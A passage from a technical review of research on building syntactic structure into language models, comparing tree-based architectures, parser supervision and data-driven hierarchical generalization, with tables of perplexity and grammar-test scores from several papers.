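p(x) = Σ_y p(x, y) ≥ Σ_{y ∈ Y′} p(x, y).

The perplexities reported for the two tree-trained models are thus upper bounds on the true ones, while the plain model's is exact.

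A win by a syntactic model is therefore stronger evidence than a loss. The tree-trained models beat the plain one on single sentences, so their true lead is at least as large as the table shows. When a syntactic model loses, the missing trees may account for part of the gap.

The estimate is usually called an "upper bound", but it may not be one for documents. Summing over 300 trees for every sentence at once would take far too much computation, so researchers fix the most probable tree for each earlier sentence and sum only over trees for the current one. The estimate can be too favourable if the fixed trees predict the next sentence better than the alternatives would.

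### Sixteen ways to compose a phrase

A Transformer Grammar combines several design decisions, and Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, varied four of them independently:

- Trees are either binary, so that every constituent has exactly two parts, or keep the number of parts that the parser gave them.
- The sequence is either top-down, with opening and closing brackets, or bottom-up, with closing brackets only.
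- The main transformer composes the phrase vector (internal composition), or a small separate network does it (external composition).
- A mask hides the parts of a finished constituent, or they stay visible.

They trained all sixteen combinations on the same 40 million words, using trees without labels such as NP and networks the size of GPT-2 small. Each cell below gives document perplexity, then SG score.

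| Trees | Order | Composition | Parts visible | Parts masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | bottom-up | external | 20.51 / 80.1 | 24.15 / 82.4 |
| Binary | bottom-up | internal | 19.99 / 77.5 | 21.32 / 79.7 |
| Binary | top-down | external | 23.62 / 80.2 | 27.21 / 80.9 |
| Binary | top-down | internal | 22.02 / 79.4 | 26.50 / 80.9 |
| Non-binary | bottom-up | external | 23.85 / 40.8 | 24.07 / 51.8 |
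| Non-binary | bottom-up | internal | 19.36 / 79.6 | 22.01 / 73.4 |
| Non-binary | top-down | external | 20.88 / 51.1 | 25.15 / 51.9 |
| Non-binary | top-down | internal | 18.11 / 78.1 | 22.30 / 75.6 |

The plain GPT-2 baseline had a perplexity of 17.31 and an SG score of 64.1, and a flat-tree model had 19.97 and 73.1. The variant with the best SG score gained 18.3 points over the plain model, but its perplexity was 40 percent higher. The variant in the bottom row with visible parts gained 14 points, about three quarters as much, with a perplexity only 5 percent higher.

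Masking raised perplexity in all eight pairs. It raised SG scores by 0.7 to 2.3 points with binary trees, but lowered them by 2.5 and 6.2 points with non-binary trees and internal composition. The masked variant in the bottom row is the original Transformer Grammar without its labels, so on this evidence, Sartran and colleagues' masking bottleneck lowers the SG score of their own design.

Four variants, all of which combine non-binary trees with external composition, scored far below the plain model on grammar. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the small composition network cannot handle a varying number of parts. A syntactic bias can therefore make a model's grammar worse if the network cannot use the structure.

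Composition accounts for less of the gain than the table might suggest. When Zhao and colleagues trained flat-tree models without composition on binary trees, the SG score rose to 78.1 for top-down and 78.6 for bottom-up sequences. The best composing variant scores about 4 points higher. However, it is the best of sixteen, and they retrained only one variant (three runs, standard deviation 0.3), so the order among the top variants is uncertain.

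The missing trees probably do not explain the large perplexity gaps. Using 300 trees instead of one lowered the flat-tree model's perplexity by 5 percent, from 20.99 to 19.97, and the missing trees, which are less likely, should lower it less. They could matter for the variant with a perplexity of 18.11 but hardly for the one at 24.15. Still, Sartran and colleagues' flat-tree model predicted documents better than their plain model, while Zhao and colleagues' flat-tree model did worse than theirs. The missing labels may partly explain this difference, since a symbol such as (NP narrows down the next word more than a bare bracket does.

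Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned ten of their models to summarize news articles, and measured word overlap with human-written summaries. The variant with the best SG score came last, at 16.0, compared with 18.8 for the plain model and 20.9 for the flat-tree model, which did best. All the syntactic models received parsed articles as input, an advantage the plain model lacked. They were also slower, taking between 26 and 84 milliseconds to generate a token, compared with 5.6 for the plain model.

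### Pushdown Layers and a measured data multiplier

*Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) dropped both the structural tokens and the hard mask. Its network tracks each word's depth, meaning the number of finished constituents that contain it. After *The dog is*, the depths are 1, 1, 0, because *the dog* is complete and *is* has not yet joined anything. When *happy* arrives, the network selects an earlier constituent to attach it to. If it selects *the dog*, then *is happy* becomes a constituent, the whole sentence becomes another, and the depths change to 2, 2, 2, 2. Each depth has a learned vector that shifts the attention a word receives, so the network can learn to skip finished phrases but is not forced to.

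On the 40-million-word newspaper corpus, this raised the SG score from 69.5 to 82.3 and the BLiMP score from 70.1 to 75.6. Perplexity hardly changed, at 19.9 against 20.1. The gains cannot come from extra positions to compute on, because the sequence is no longer than the text.

Murty and colleagues then trained plain and Pushdown models on 10, 50 and 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. The plain model needed more than 40 million tokens to overtake a Pushdown model trained on 10 million, and they estimated that Pushdown models need three to five times less data overall. This is the data multiplier from the loss formula, but for grammar scores instead of loss. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the multiplier stays constant, because observing a fivefold difference requires a plain model trained on five times as much text, and theirs stopped at 100 million tokens. The only plain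 model in the comparison trained on more than that was the released GPT-2 small.

The gain was much smaller in a reimplementation. In *GiLT*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a Pushdown model and a plain Transformer-XL in a shared code base on the same newspaper corpus. The Pushdown model scored 74.6 on SG and the plain model scored 72.1, a lead of 2.5 points, compared with the 12.8 that Murty and colleagues had found. On a tenth of BLiMP, the Pushdown model was slightly behind. Huang and colleagues averaged the suites differently, but their plain model was also stronger. Across these papers, plain transformers trained on this corpus score from 64.1 to 72.1, a spread more than half as large as most of the leads that researchers attribute to structure.

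### GPST from 116 million to 9 billion tokens

Every design so far depends on a parser. Hu, Ji and colleagues (2024) removed it in *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* so they could train on unparsed web text. Their model, GPST, has two connected networks. A composition network scores the ways of splitting a sentence into nested pairs and picks the best tree. It learns by predicting each word from the context on both sides. A generating network then learns to produce the words from left to right, along with an action that merges the top two items on a stack. Training alternates between choosing trees and updating both networks.

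| Unique training tokens | Network size | Plain SG score | GPST SG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 million | GPT-2 small | 66.6 | 73.4 |
| 9 billion | GPT-2 small | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| 9 billion | GPT-2 medium | 83.0 | 87.2 |

At the small size, GPST's lead of 6.8 points disappeared when the text grew 78-fold. Much of its 4.2-point lead at the medium size comes from the agreement suites, so it is weak evidence that a larger network keeps the benefit. The medium plain model scored 64.9 on agreement and the small one 79.0, an odd result for the larger of two networks trained on the same text. If the medium plain model had matched the small one on agreement, GPST's overall lead would have been 1.9 points. Hu, Ji and colleagues warn that the scores have a large variance, and cite the medium model's result as an example.

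There is also no medium-sized run on the smaller corpus, so it is unknown whether the lead at that size grew or shrank. Training repeated the smaller corpus far more often, with about 43 passes (5 billion tokens in total) compared with fewer than two passes over the larger one (15 billion tokens).

### How far GiLT's claim about scale reaches

Huang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about scale. Their model, GiLT, uses dependency graphs, which link words directly (a verb to its subject, for example) without grouping them into phrases. As GiLT reads each word, it predicts that word's links to earlier words. For each word in the partial graph, it then computes the number of links, the distance from the current word and the depth below the root. It uses these numbers to adjust attention, much as Pushdown Layers uses depths.

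The best version of GiLT was trained on the 40-million-word newspaper corpus with automatically parsed semantic graphs, which record relations of meaning such as who did what. It scored 79.7 on the SG suites, against 72.1 for the plain model, with almost the same perplexity. With ordinary syntactic dependency trees, GiLT scored 72.3, so the grammatical annotation by itself added almost nothing.

GiLT has more parameters than the 252-million-parameter baseline, so Huang and colleagues also trained a plain model with 334 million. It scored 71.8, and they concluded that "simply scaling up" a plain model "fails to improve syntactic generalization". The result makes it unlikely that GiLT's gain comes from its extra parameters, but it is very limited evidence about scale, because the larger model is only a third bigger and was trained on the same 40 million words. In Sartran and colleagues' experiments,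 the scores of plain models of the smaller size had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across random starts, so a comparison of two runs could easily miss a real improvement of 2 or 3 points.

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment shows that a model trained on more text can outperform GiLT without graphs. The released GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, close to the size of their enlarged model, but it was trained on billions of tokens of web text. It scored 79.4, and further training on the newspaper corpus, still without graphs, raised its score to 84.6, well above GiLT trained from scratch.

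Adding GiLT's graph layers to the same pretrained network before that further training gave 85.5. Structure therefore added 0.9 points, compared with 7.6 for the models trained from scratch. The share of errors that GiLT avoided also fell, from 27 percent to 6 percent, so a ceiling on the scores does not explain the drop. But the pretrained network was given the graphs late, in half of its layers and on a small part of its total training text. A model trained with structure on billions of words from the start might keep more of the lead.

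## Adding parser supervision to pretrained encoders and to models with little data

GiLT's graphs helped a network trained from scratch far more than one already trained on billions of tokens. If training on more text can replace built-in grammar, then parser supervision in general should do little for models pretrained on a lot of text and help most where text is scarce.

Most experiments on large-scale pretraining used encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which predict masked words from the words on both sides. Researchers pretrain an encoder on a large corpus (about 3.3 billion tokens for BERT) and then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of a particular task.

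### Parsing practice before language-understanding tasks

Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, added a step between pretraining and fine-tuning that trained the encoder to parse. The training data was a treebank of dependency trees, which attach each word to another word, called its head. Glavaš and Vulić put only a thin scoring layer on top of the encoder, so most of what the network learned about syntax had to go into the encoder's own parameters. After this training, BERT found the right head for 91.9 percent of English words and RoBERTa for 93.0 percent, close to the state of the art.

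They then fine-tuned the encoders on three kinds of task. In natural language inference (NLI), the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. PAWS asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and SIQA asks multiple-choice questions about social situations. They also tested the NLI models on HANS, a set of inference problems that a model gets wrong if it relies on shared words. For instance, *The judge was thanked by the lawyer* does not imply *The judge thanked the lawyer*.

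| Test | BERT, no parsing practice | BERT, practice with all parameters | BERT, practice with adapters only | RoBERTa, no parsing practice | RoBERTa, practice with all parameters | RoBERTa, practice with adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| HANS | 53.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| PAWS | 92.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
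| SIQA | 60.7 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

In the adapter versions, parser training updates only small added modules. The encoder's original parameters stay frozen, so it cannot lose what it learned in pretraining.

The only sizeable gain is BERT's 3.4 points on HANS. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that RoBERTa had already learned the same information from its larger pretraining corpus. That fits the prediction, but the adapter version of BERT gained nothing on HANS, so the 3.4 points may be partly noise. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa adds 14.1 points on HANS without any parser supervision.

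Training on parsing seemed more useful for transfer between languages. Glavaš and Vulić trained mBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on about a hundred languages, to parse Turkish or Chinese. They then fine-tuned it on an English task and tested it on that task in the language it had learned to parse. On questions about causes and effects, accuracy rose from 52.0 to 57.4 percent in Turkish (guessing gives 50) and from 61.2 to 65.4 percent in Chinese. On identifying Chinese paraphrases, it rose from 76.4 to 78.7 percent with adapters.

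To test whether the trees caused the improvement, Glavaš and Vulić replaced parsing with ordinary masked-word training on the same treebank sentences. This gave 56.4, 63.2 and 78.6, so most of the improvement came from seeing more Turkish and Chinese text. The remaining gain credited to the trees is probably an overestimate, because they ran this control only where parsing had already done well. XLM-R, a multilingual encoder pretrained on far more text in these languages, gained less from parsing and often did worse with it.

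A null result like this could mean either that the encoder had already learned the trees' content during pretraining or that the tasks did not require it. Glavaš and Vulić compared the encoder's vectors before and after each kind of training and found evidence for both explanations. The lower layers barely changed, which suggests that the trees added little new information there. In BERT's upper layers, training on parsing changed the vectors about as much as fine-tuning on inference did, but in a different way. BERT thus seems to have learned something from the treebank that did not help with inference.

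### Trees from annotators and trees from parsers

A better test of redundancy needs a task that clearly depends on syntax. In *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used semantic role labelling, in which the model works out who did what to whom. In *The dog bit the postman*, it should label *the dog* as the biter and *the postman* as the one bitten. They gave BERT the dependency tree of every sentence, both during fine-tuning and at test time, instead of teaching it to parse. A small network passed information along the tree's links and fed its output into BERT's attention layers.

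The scores below are F1 on newspaper text, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed and wrong labels.

| Source of the test trees | Heads correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No trees | – | 87.5 |
| General-purpose parser | 84.2% | 87.4 |
| Parser trained on the same kind of text | 92.7% | 87.5 |
| Human annotators | 100% by definition | 91.0 |

Human-annotated parse trees raised the score by 3.5 points, while automatically generated trees didn't raise it at all. Human-annotated trees also still helped models with better pretraining. Using a simpler way of attaching the trees, Sachan and colleagues found gains of 2.6 points for BERT, 2.2 for a larger BERT and 2.0 for the large version of RoBERTa. These gains eliminated 21, 19 and 19 percent of the errors each model made without the trees, so the point gains shrank mostly because the stronger models had fewer errors left to fix.

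Human trees contain more than grammar, so this result may not be a counterexample to the idea that data replace grammar. An annotator who decides what *with a telescope* attaches to in *She saw the man with a telescope* has to understand the situation. The phrases that receive role labels are also constituents of the annotated sentence, so a correct tree contains part of the answer. An automatic parser has no such extra information because it works from the same words that BERT receives.

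The comparison is somewhat unfair to the better parser, because its row comes from a model fine-tuned on human trees and then tested on automatic ones. That model had learned to rely too heavily on trees. Sachan and colleagues confirmed that errors in the test trees hurt models more when they had been fine-tuned on human trees. But the general-purpose parser supplied trees for both fine-tuning and testing, and there was still no gain.

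Even human-annotated trees did not help models recognize names (89.0 against 89.2). For identifying relations between people, places and organizations, only automatic trees were available, and the score rose by 0.3 points or fell by 4.6, depending on how the network used them.

### Learning from a syntactic teacher

The clearest evidence that a well-trained encoder can still gain from parser-derived grammar comes from Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders*. They added the grammar during pretraining through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities. The teacher, a recurrent neural network grammar, was too slow to train on BERT's whole corpus, so they trained it on 3.6 million automatically parsed sentences, about 3 percent of the total. The student was a standard BERT trained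 on the whole corpus. For each masked word, half of the student's training signal came from the true word and half from the teacher.

The teacher works from left to right, whereas BERT uses both sides. In *The dogs by the window ___ the cat*, the words on the left favour plural verbs such as *bark* and *chase*, but *bark the cat* is ungrammatical. Kuncoro and colleagues therefore trained another teacher from right to left and combined the two:

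p(w | left, right) ∝ t(w | left) · r(w | right) / q(w).

Here t and r are the two teachers' probabilities for the word w, and q is the word's overall frequency. Dividing by q avoids counting that frequency twice. *Bark* has a high t but a low r, while *chase* has high values for both.

The student beat standard BERT on every task that required a structured answer. The gains were small for labeling semantic roles (86.1 to 86.4) and for identifying which expressions refer to the same thing (72.7 to 73.7). The parsing score rose from 95.35 to 95.70, which removes 7.6 percent of the errors. On GLUE, a collection of mostly classification tasks, the average fell from 80.3 to 80.0. Scores rose by 2.2 points on the GLUE task that tests grammatical acceptability and fell by an average of 0.7 on the other seven.

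As a control, Kuncoro and colleagues distilled ordinary LSTM teachers, trained on the same sentences, into BERT. This mostly made BERT worse, so they credited the gains to the grammar's hierarchical bias. But the grammar's predictions also relied on trees from a parser that had access to the whole sentence, including the words still to come, and the LSTMs' predictions did not. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the parser rather than from composition.

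The student's advantage was larger when Kuncoro and colleagues fine-tuned on only 5 percent of the labelled examples. The student then made 16 percent fewer parsing errors, and its error reduction on semantic roles grew from 2.2 to 3.5 percent. This fits the idea that grammar matters more when data are scarce, although only the labelled data were reduced and the pretraining corpus stayed the same size.

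In *Improving BERT Pretraining with Syntactic Supervision*, Tziafas, Kogkalidis and colleagues (2021) claim that syntactic supervision reduces the amount of text needed for pretraining. They trained a Dutch version of BERT to fill in masked words and also to predict each word's supertag, a label that describes how the word combines with its neighbours. The labels came from an automatically parsed corpus of nearly 800 million words. Their model performed about as well as two established Dutch encoders trained on much larger corpora. On one name-recognition test, for example, it scored 87.0, while the other two scored 87.4 and 84.8.

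Tziafas and colleagues call this strong evidence for building structure into pretraining. The evidence would be stronger if they had reported results for the same network trained on the same corpus without supertags. At this scale, a smaller corpus may be enough for such tasks even without them. The clearest lead, 58.3 percent of sentences parsed correctly against 56.9 and 56.8, is on a test whose labels come from the same grammatical scheme as the supertags.

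For well-pretrained encoders, the prediction largely held. Automatic parses did not consistently improve language understanding, and distillation brought small gains on tasks close to syntax. Human annotation was the exception. It remained useful in these experiments regardless of how much extra text was used, but it is unavailable for new sentences.

### Five languages with little text

Glavaš and Vulić expected formal syntax to remain useful where there is too little text for large-scale pretraining. Gessler and Schneider tested this in *Syntactic Inductive Bias in Transformer Language Models* (2023) on Wolof (about 0.5 million tokens), Coptic (1 million), Maltese (2.1 million), Uyghur (2.4 million) and Ancient Greek (9.1 million). Their baseline was MicroBERT, an encoder about 1 percent of BERT's size, because large networks do badly on so little text.

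They added three kinds of syntactic bias that had worked in English, using trees from an automatic parser. The phrase loss is lower when words in the same small phrase have similar attention patterns. The tree loss moves a word's vector towards a combination of the vectors of the words that depend on it. Local attention adds a copy of the attention mechanism that is limited to words within a few links in the tree, and the network learns how much weight to give it.

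| Model | Parsing, 5 languages | Recognizing names, 3 languages | Five other tasks, 4 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MicroBERT | 77.9 | 84.4 | 68.3 |
| Phrase loss | 77.1 | 86.0 | 68.4 |
| Tree loss | 77.6 | 88.0 | 66.9 |
| Both losses | 77.2 | 87.8 | 66.4 |
| Both losses and local attention | 76.6 | 85.4 | not tested |

The syntactic losses did not help with parsing, the most syntactic task. They helped with names, by up to 3.6 points on average, and made little difference or did harm elsewhere. With both losses, the gain on names was largest for the language with the least text, as predicted (5.5 points for Wolof, 3.9 for Maltese and 1.0 for Uyghur). However, the scores are noisy. The Wolof data for this task contain only 10,800 tokens, and when Gessler and Schneider added training on human-made part-of-speech tags to the plain model, its Wolof score fell by nearly 6 points.

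Poor parsing could explain the weak results. A parser's accuracy depends on the treebank it is trained on, and the Wolof treebank in this experiment has fewer than 10,000 tokens, compared with about 250,000 in the English one. Languages with little text usually have little annotation too, so it is hardest to supply grammar for the languages it should help most.

Gessler and Schneider doubted this explanation after a follow-up in English. They trained on about 2 million tokens with trees from either the standard parser or a higher-quality source, and the better trees brought no larger benefit. But the standard English parser is already good, so this result leaves open what would happen if Uyghur or Wolof trees became as good as English ones. The plain models, which used no trees, also differed by 1.3 points on names between the two conditions, so a modest effect of parse quality would have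 been hard to detect.

Gessler and Schneider also concluded from the English runs that the bias matters less as text increases. On 2 million tokens, both losses together raised the score on names from 60.1 to 61.5. They report that all but one of the biased models trained on 100 million tokens did worse than the plain one, but their scores show two that did better, one by 2.3 points, more than any gain on the smaller corpus. A larger network trained on 100 million tokens did worse with every version of the bias. These results are too erratic to establish a trend in either direction.

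Another explanation is that the losses apply only to small subtrees, mostly simple noun phrases, which a network may learn easily even from little text. Gessler and Schneider suggest that a bias towards the structure of whole clauses, such as the link between a verb and its subject, might help more. This seems plausible, since plain models make many of their errors in English on the longer links.

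The simple form of the prediction failed here, because syntactic supervision was not reliably more valuable with less text, at least with these methods and the available parsers.

### Extra losses on small English corpora

The prediction is more accurate in English experiments where researchers deliberately limit the training text but have a good parser. In this setting, models that generate trees along with words gain several points on grammar tests, but they take a lot of computation to run. Using the trees only in the training loss takes less, because the finished model works exactly like a plain transformer. Qian and colleagues tried an early version of this approach and found that it helped less than generating the trees.

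Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, had more success by supervising attention. Their idea is that a network predicting a word should attend most to the earlier words that are close to it in the tree. If D(i+1, j) is the number of links between the next word and an earlier word j, the target attention is

S(i, j) = exp(−D(i+1, j)) / Σₖ exp(−D(i+1, k)),

where the sum runs over all the earlier words. Take the moment before *is* in *The author next to the senators is good*. In a dependency tree where *author* attaches directly to *is*, the distance to *author* is 1 and the distance to *senators* is 4. The target attention is then about 52 percent for *author* and under 3 percent for *senators*, even though *senators* stands right beside the verb.

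The total loss is the usual next-word loss plus λ times the divergence between this target and the network's actual attention. Yoshida and colleagues applied it to a single attention head out of 144, with λ = 0.5, and trained a network of GPT-2 small's size on the newspaper corpus of about 40 million words. The results on the syntactic generalization suites were:

| Distances used in the extra loss | SG score |
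|---|---|
| None (plain transformer) | 71.7 |
| Random numbers | 69.0 |
| Distance in the word sequence | 70.1 |
| Constituency tree | 75.8 |
| Dependency tree | 77.1 |

The two control rows show that the gain comes from the trees, not just from adding a loss. Perplexity stayed about the same with dependency trees. Each score averages only two runs. The chosen number of heads and value of λ also scored highest on these suites, so some of the 5.4 points may come from choosing settings that suited the test.

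Applying the loss to more heads or giving it more weight lowered the score. The dependency version also scored lower than the plain model on sentences that mislead human readers. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that a network with better syntax may no longer assign high surprisal to such sentences, in which case the lower score would not mean that its grammar is worse.

The experiment does not show how much data parser supervision saves, because Yoshida and colleagues did not train plain models on increasing amounts of text to find where they catch up. Their paper also mentions models trained on at least 250 times as much text (GPT-2, Gopher and Chinchilla), but those models all scored higher than 77.1, so the difference in training text does not measure the data saved.

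*Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2024) gives a more direct figure. It adds a loss that uses the brackets of an automatic parse to push certain internal vectors of the network toward being perpendicular. On a Wikipedia corpus of about 100 million words, this loss raised syntactic generalization by up to 9.5 points, and the regularized model outperformed a plain one with less than half the training text, a data multiplier of more than 2. The method adds no brackets to the text, so sequences don't get longer. Further training a pretrained Llama model with the same loss also improved its grammar scores, so large-scale pretraining had not entirely removed the benefit.

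### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, shows how syntactic biases compare with other ways of training language models with less data. In its main tracks, entrants train models on 10 or 100 million words, and the organizers score the models on grammar and language understanding.

Charpentier and Samuel won these tracks in 2023 and 2024 with models that used no parse trees. In their 2023 model, ELC-BERT (*Not all layers are equally as important*), each layer learns how much weight to give the output of every earlier layer. Their 2024 model, GPT-BERT (*GPT or BERT: why not both?*), is a single network trained both to fill in masked words and to predict the next word.

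*Increasing the Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure Building* (Momen, Arps and Kallmeyer, 2023) describes a competition entry with a built-in preference for hierarchy. The model infers a structure for each sentence without a parser and uses it to guide attention. It improved on some of the 39 tasks but did not consistently beat the organizers' plain RoBERTa baseline.

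A ranking of whole systems cannot isolate the effect of one component, and the organizers found in 2024 that scores rose strongly with training compute. ELC-BERT or GPT-BERT might have scored even higher with a syntactic loss. But even with only 10 million words of training data, entrants gained more from changing the layers and the training objective than from building in syntax.

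## How plain transformers come to prefer hierarchical rules from data alone

A built-in bias towards phrase structure stops being an advantage once a plain transformer has learned the same bias from its training text. Grammar benchmarks cannot show directly whether this has happened, because a model may pass an agreement test either because it prefers rules based on phrases or because it has seen enough examples of that construction to learn it separately. To find out which, researchers train a model on examples that fit two different rules and then test it on sentences where the rules give different answers.

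### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers form a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so *The zebra does chuckle* becomes *Does the zebra chuckle?* A learner who sees only such sentences could adopt a hierarchical rule (move the auxiliary of the main clause) or a linear one (move the first auxiliary). For *Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle*, the hierarchical rule gives *Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?* but the linear rule gives *Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?* Chomsky argued that children rarely hear such questions and yet all learn the hierarchical rule, so they must have an innate preference for it. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

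McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, put neural networks in the same position. They generated artificial sentences from a 75-word vocabulary and trained networks either to copy a sentence or to turn it into a question. The questions in the training set never had a relative clause inside the subject, although some of the copied sentences did. The researchers then checked which auxiliary the networks put first in questions whose subject did contain a relative clause. In a second task, the networks changed past-tense sentences to the present tense. For *my zebra by the yaks swam*, the hierarchical rule gives *swims*, which agrees with the subject, *zebra*, and the linear rule gives *swim*, which agrees with the nearest noun, *yaks*.

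The table gives the percentage of test sentences on which each network followed the hierarchical rule (medians of 100 runs). A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1 | 4 |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78 | 0 |
| GRU with parse brackets added to the text | 35 | 0 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 5 | 5 |
| Tree-shaped network with correct parses | 99 | 94 |
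| Tree-shaped network with the same branching for every sentence | 5 | 7 |

Only the tree-shaped network with correct parses followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It could also learn the linear rule perfectly for questions when the training examples required it, so the trees made it prefer the hierarchical rule without preventing it from learning the linear one. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may require syntactic structure in the architecture. But they tested no transformers, and they trained every network to map an input sentence to an output sentence, a choice of training task that turned out to matter a great deal.

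### Longer training and the prediction of every word

The first transformers researchers tried on these tasks also followed the linear rule, with hierarchical scores below 20 percent. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) attributed this partly to earlier teams ending training too early, when accuracy on familiar sentence types stopped improving. At that point, Murty and colleagues' own transformers averaged less than 40 percent on new types of question and less than 50 percent on tense. With much longer training, both averages rose to around 80 percent, and several runs came close to 100.

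When a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, the delay is called "grokking". It happened most often in networks of intermediate depth. Very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never succeeded, which may also help explain the earlier failures. The training set stayed at 100,000 examples, so the change came from training longer on the same data. Murty and colleagues did not test how the result depends on the number of examples.

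The results also conflict because the networks were trained to predict different things. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on up to five tasks, including German questions and English passives. A language model learns to predict every word of the training text, including the sentence it will later turn into a question. Sequence-to-sequence training, which McCoy and colleagues had used, counts only errors in the output. Language modelling was the only objective that consistently led to hierarchical generalization on all five tasks. A GRU trained as a language model also learned the hierarchical rule for questions, whereas one trained on sequence-to-sequence pairs did not. The training objective therefore explains part of what had looked like a limitation of recurrent networks.

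Ahuja and colleagues explain this by simplicity. If the only task is to choose an auxiliary, "take the first one" is the simpler rule. But a language model must account for whole sentences, and a grammar that defines a noun phrase once and reuses it can do this more compactly than a grammar without phrases. To test the idea, they built grammars of both kinds for a simple agreement task and compared their probabilities given the data:

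P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) · P(grammar).

The first factor on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data, and the second is larger for simpler grammars. Transformers tended to generalize hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar had the higher probability, but failed to in a case where the linear grammar was more probable. This supports the explanation, although it is a correlation across a few constructed grammars.

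A transformer can learn the hierarchical rule and still keep the linear one, so it can contain a rule that it mostly does not follow. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that followed the hierarchical rule on 30 percent of the new questions, and searched for attention heads to switch off. Switching off one set left a network that always followed the hierarchical rule, and switching off another left one that never did. They could detect both networks through most of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a linear network, which suggests that unambiguous examples prevent the competing rule from forming.

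### The sentences that decide which rule wins

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the preference to center-embedded sentences, in which a relative clause interrupts the main clause, as in *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*. They kept the ambiguous questions the same and changed only the declarative sentences that the transformer had to copy, training 50 runs in each condition. When the copied sentences had center embedding, most runs learned the hierarchical rule for forming questions. No runs learned it when relative clauses came only at the end, as in *My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait*, or when there were no copied sentences.

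This fits well with the finding about training objectives. A language model has to predict the auxiliary after an embedded clause, and that auxiliary agrees with the subject, which may be several words back. A network scored only on its output can copy the auxiliary without working out what it agrees with. Center-embedded sentences may therefore teach the language model much more about phrases than they teach the other network.

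Mixtures of the two sentence types made training unreliable. Some runs switched back and forth between the rules, and those that settled ended at either 0 or 100 percent. Yet every run had similar training loss and perfect accuracy on familiar sentence types, so neither measure indicated which rule a model had learned.

The variety of sentence structures in the training data also mattered. When the center-embedded sentences had fewer than five tree shapes, the transformers memorized the shapes and could not extend the rule to new ones. Between about 5 and 20 shapes, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the transformers reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Natural text contains far more than 50 shapes, which should favour a general rule, but it also mixes simple and center-embedded sentences, which made training unstable in these experiments. Qin and colleagues used a 72-word vocabulary,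 so their results cannot show which effect dominates in natural text.

### Representing a grammatical feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report the most detailed measurements for natural text in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained the encoder RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and books, training three models on each amount. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words. Each model then learned to sort sentences into two classes from examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one.

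Suppose that in training, every sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in *-ing* and contains the word *the*, while sentences in the second class have neither property. *The cats who eat mice are purring* belongs to the first class and *Cats who are eating mice purr* to the second. The test then uses sentences such as *Cats who eat mice are purring*, which has a main verb ending in *-ing* but lacks *the*. Warstadt and colleagues paired each of four grammatical features with each of five superficial ones, such as sentence length and capitalized words, to make 20 such tasks. They scored each model from −1 (it always followed the superficial rule) to 1 (it always followed the grammatical rule).

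A model could fail this test because it cannot detect the main verb, so Warstadt and colleagues first trained every model on unambiguous versions, in which only one feature separated the classes. Most models did almost perfectly, even on new sentence templates and, where the feature depended on particular words, on new words. However, models trained on less than 100 million words did badly on two of the four grammatical features. By 100 million words, then, the models represented all four well enough to use them.

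Given ambiguous examples, even the models trained on a billion words mostly followed the superficial rule rather than the grammatical one. Only RoBERTa-base preferred the grammatical rule fairly regularly, and it still chose the superficial rule much of the time. Models thus needed more than ten times as much text to prefer grammatical features as to represent them.

Warstadt and colleagues also measured how easily each model could change its preference. They replaced some of the 10,000 ambiguous training examples with examples that only the grammatical rule could explain:

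| Words of pretraining | Unambiguous examples needed before the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | transition incomplete even with 100 |
| 10 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | transition already under way with none |

The preference therefore strengthens gradually, well before it shows up in fully ambiguous tasks. The last step is the least certain. Another team trained the single 30-billion-word model on a different mix of text, so the amount of text may not be the only reason it did better. It is also unclear where the change occurs, because there are no models trained on between 1 and 30 billion words.

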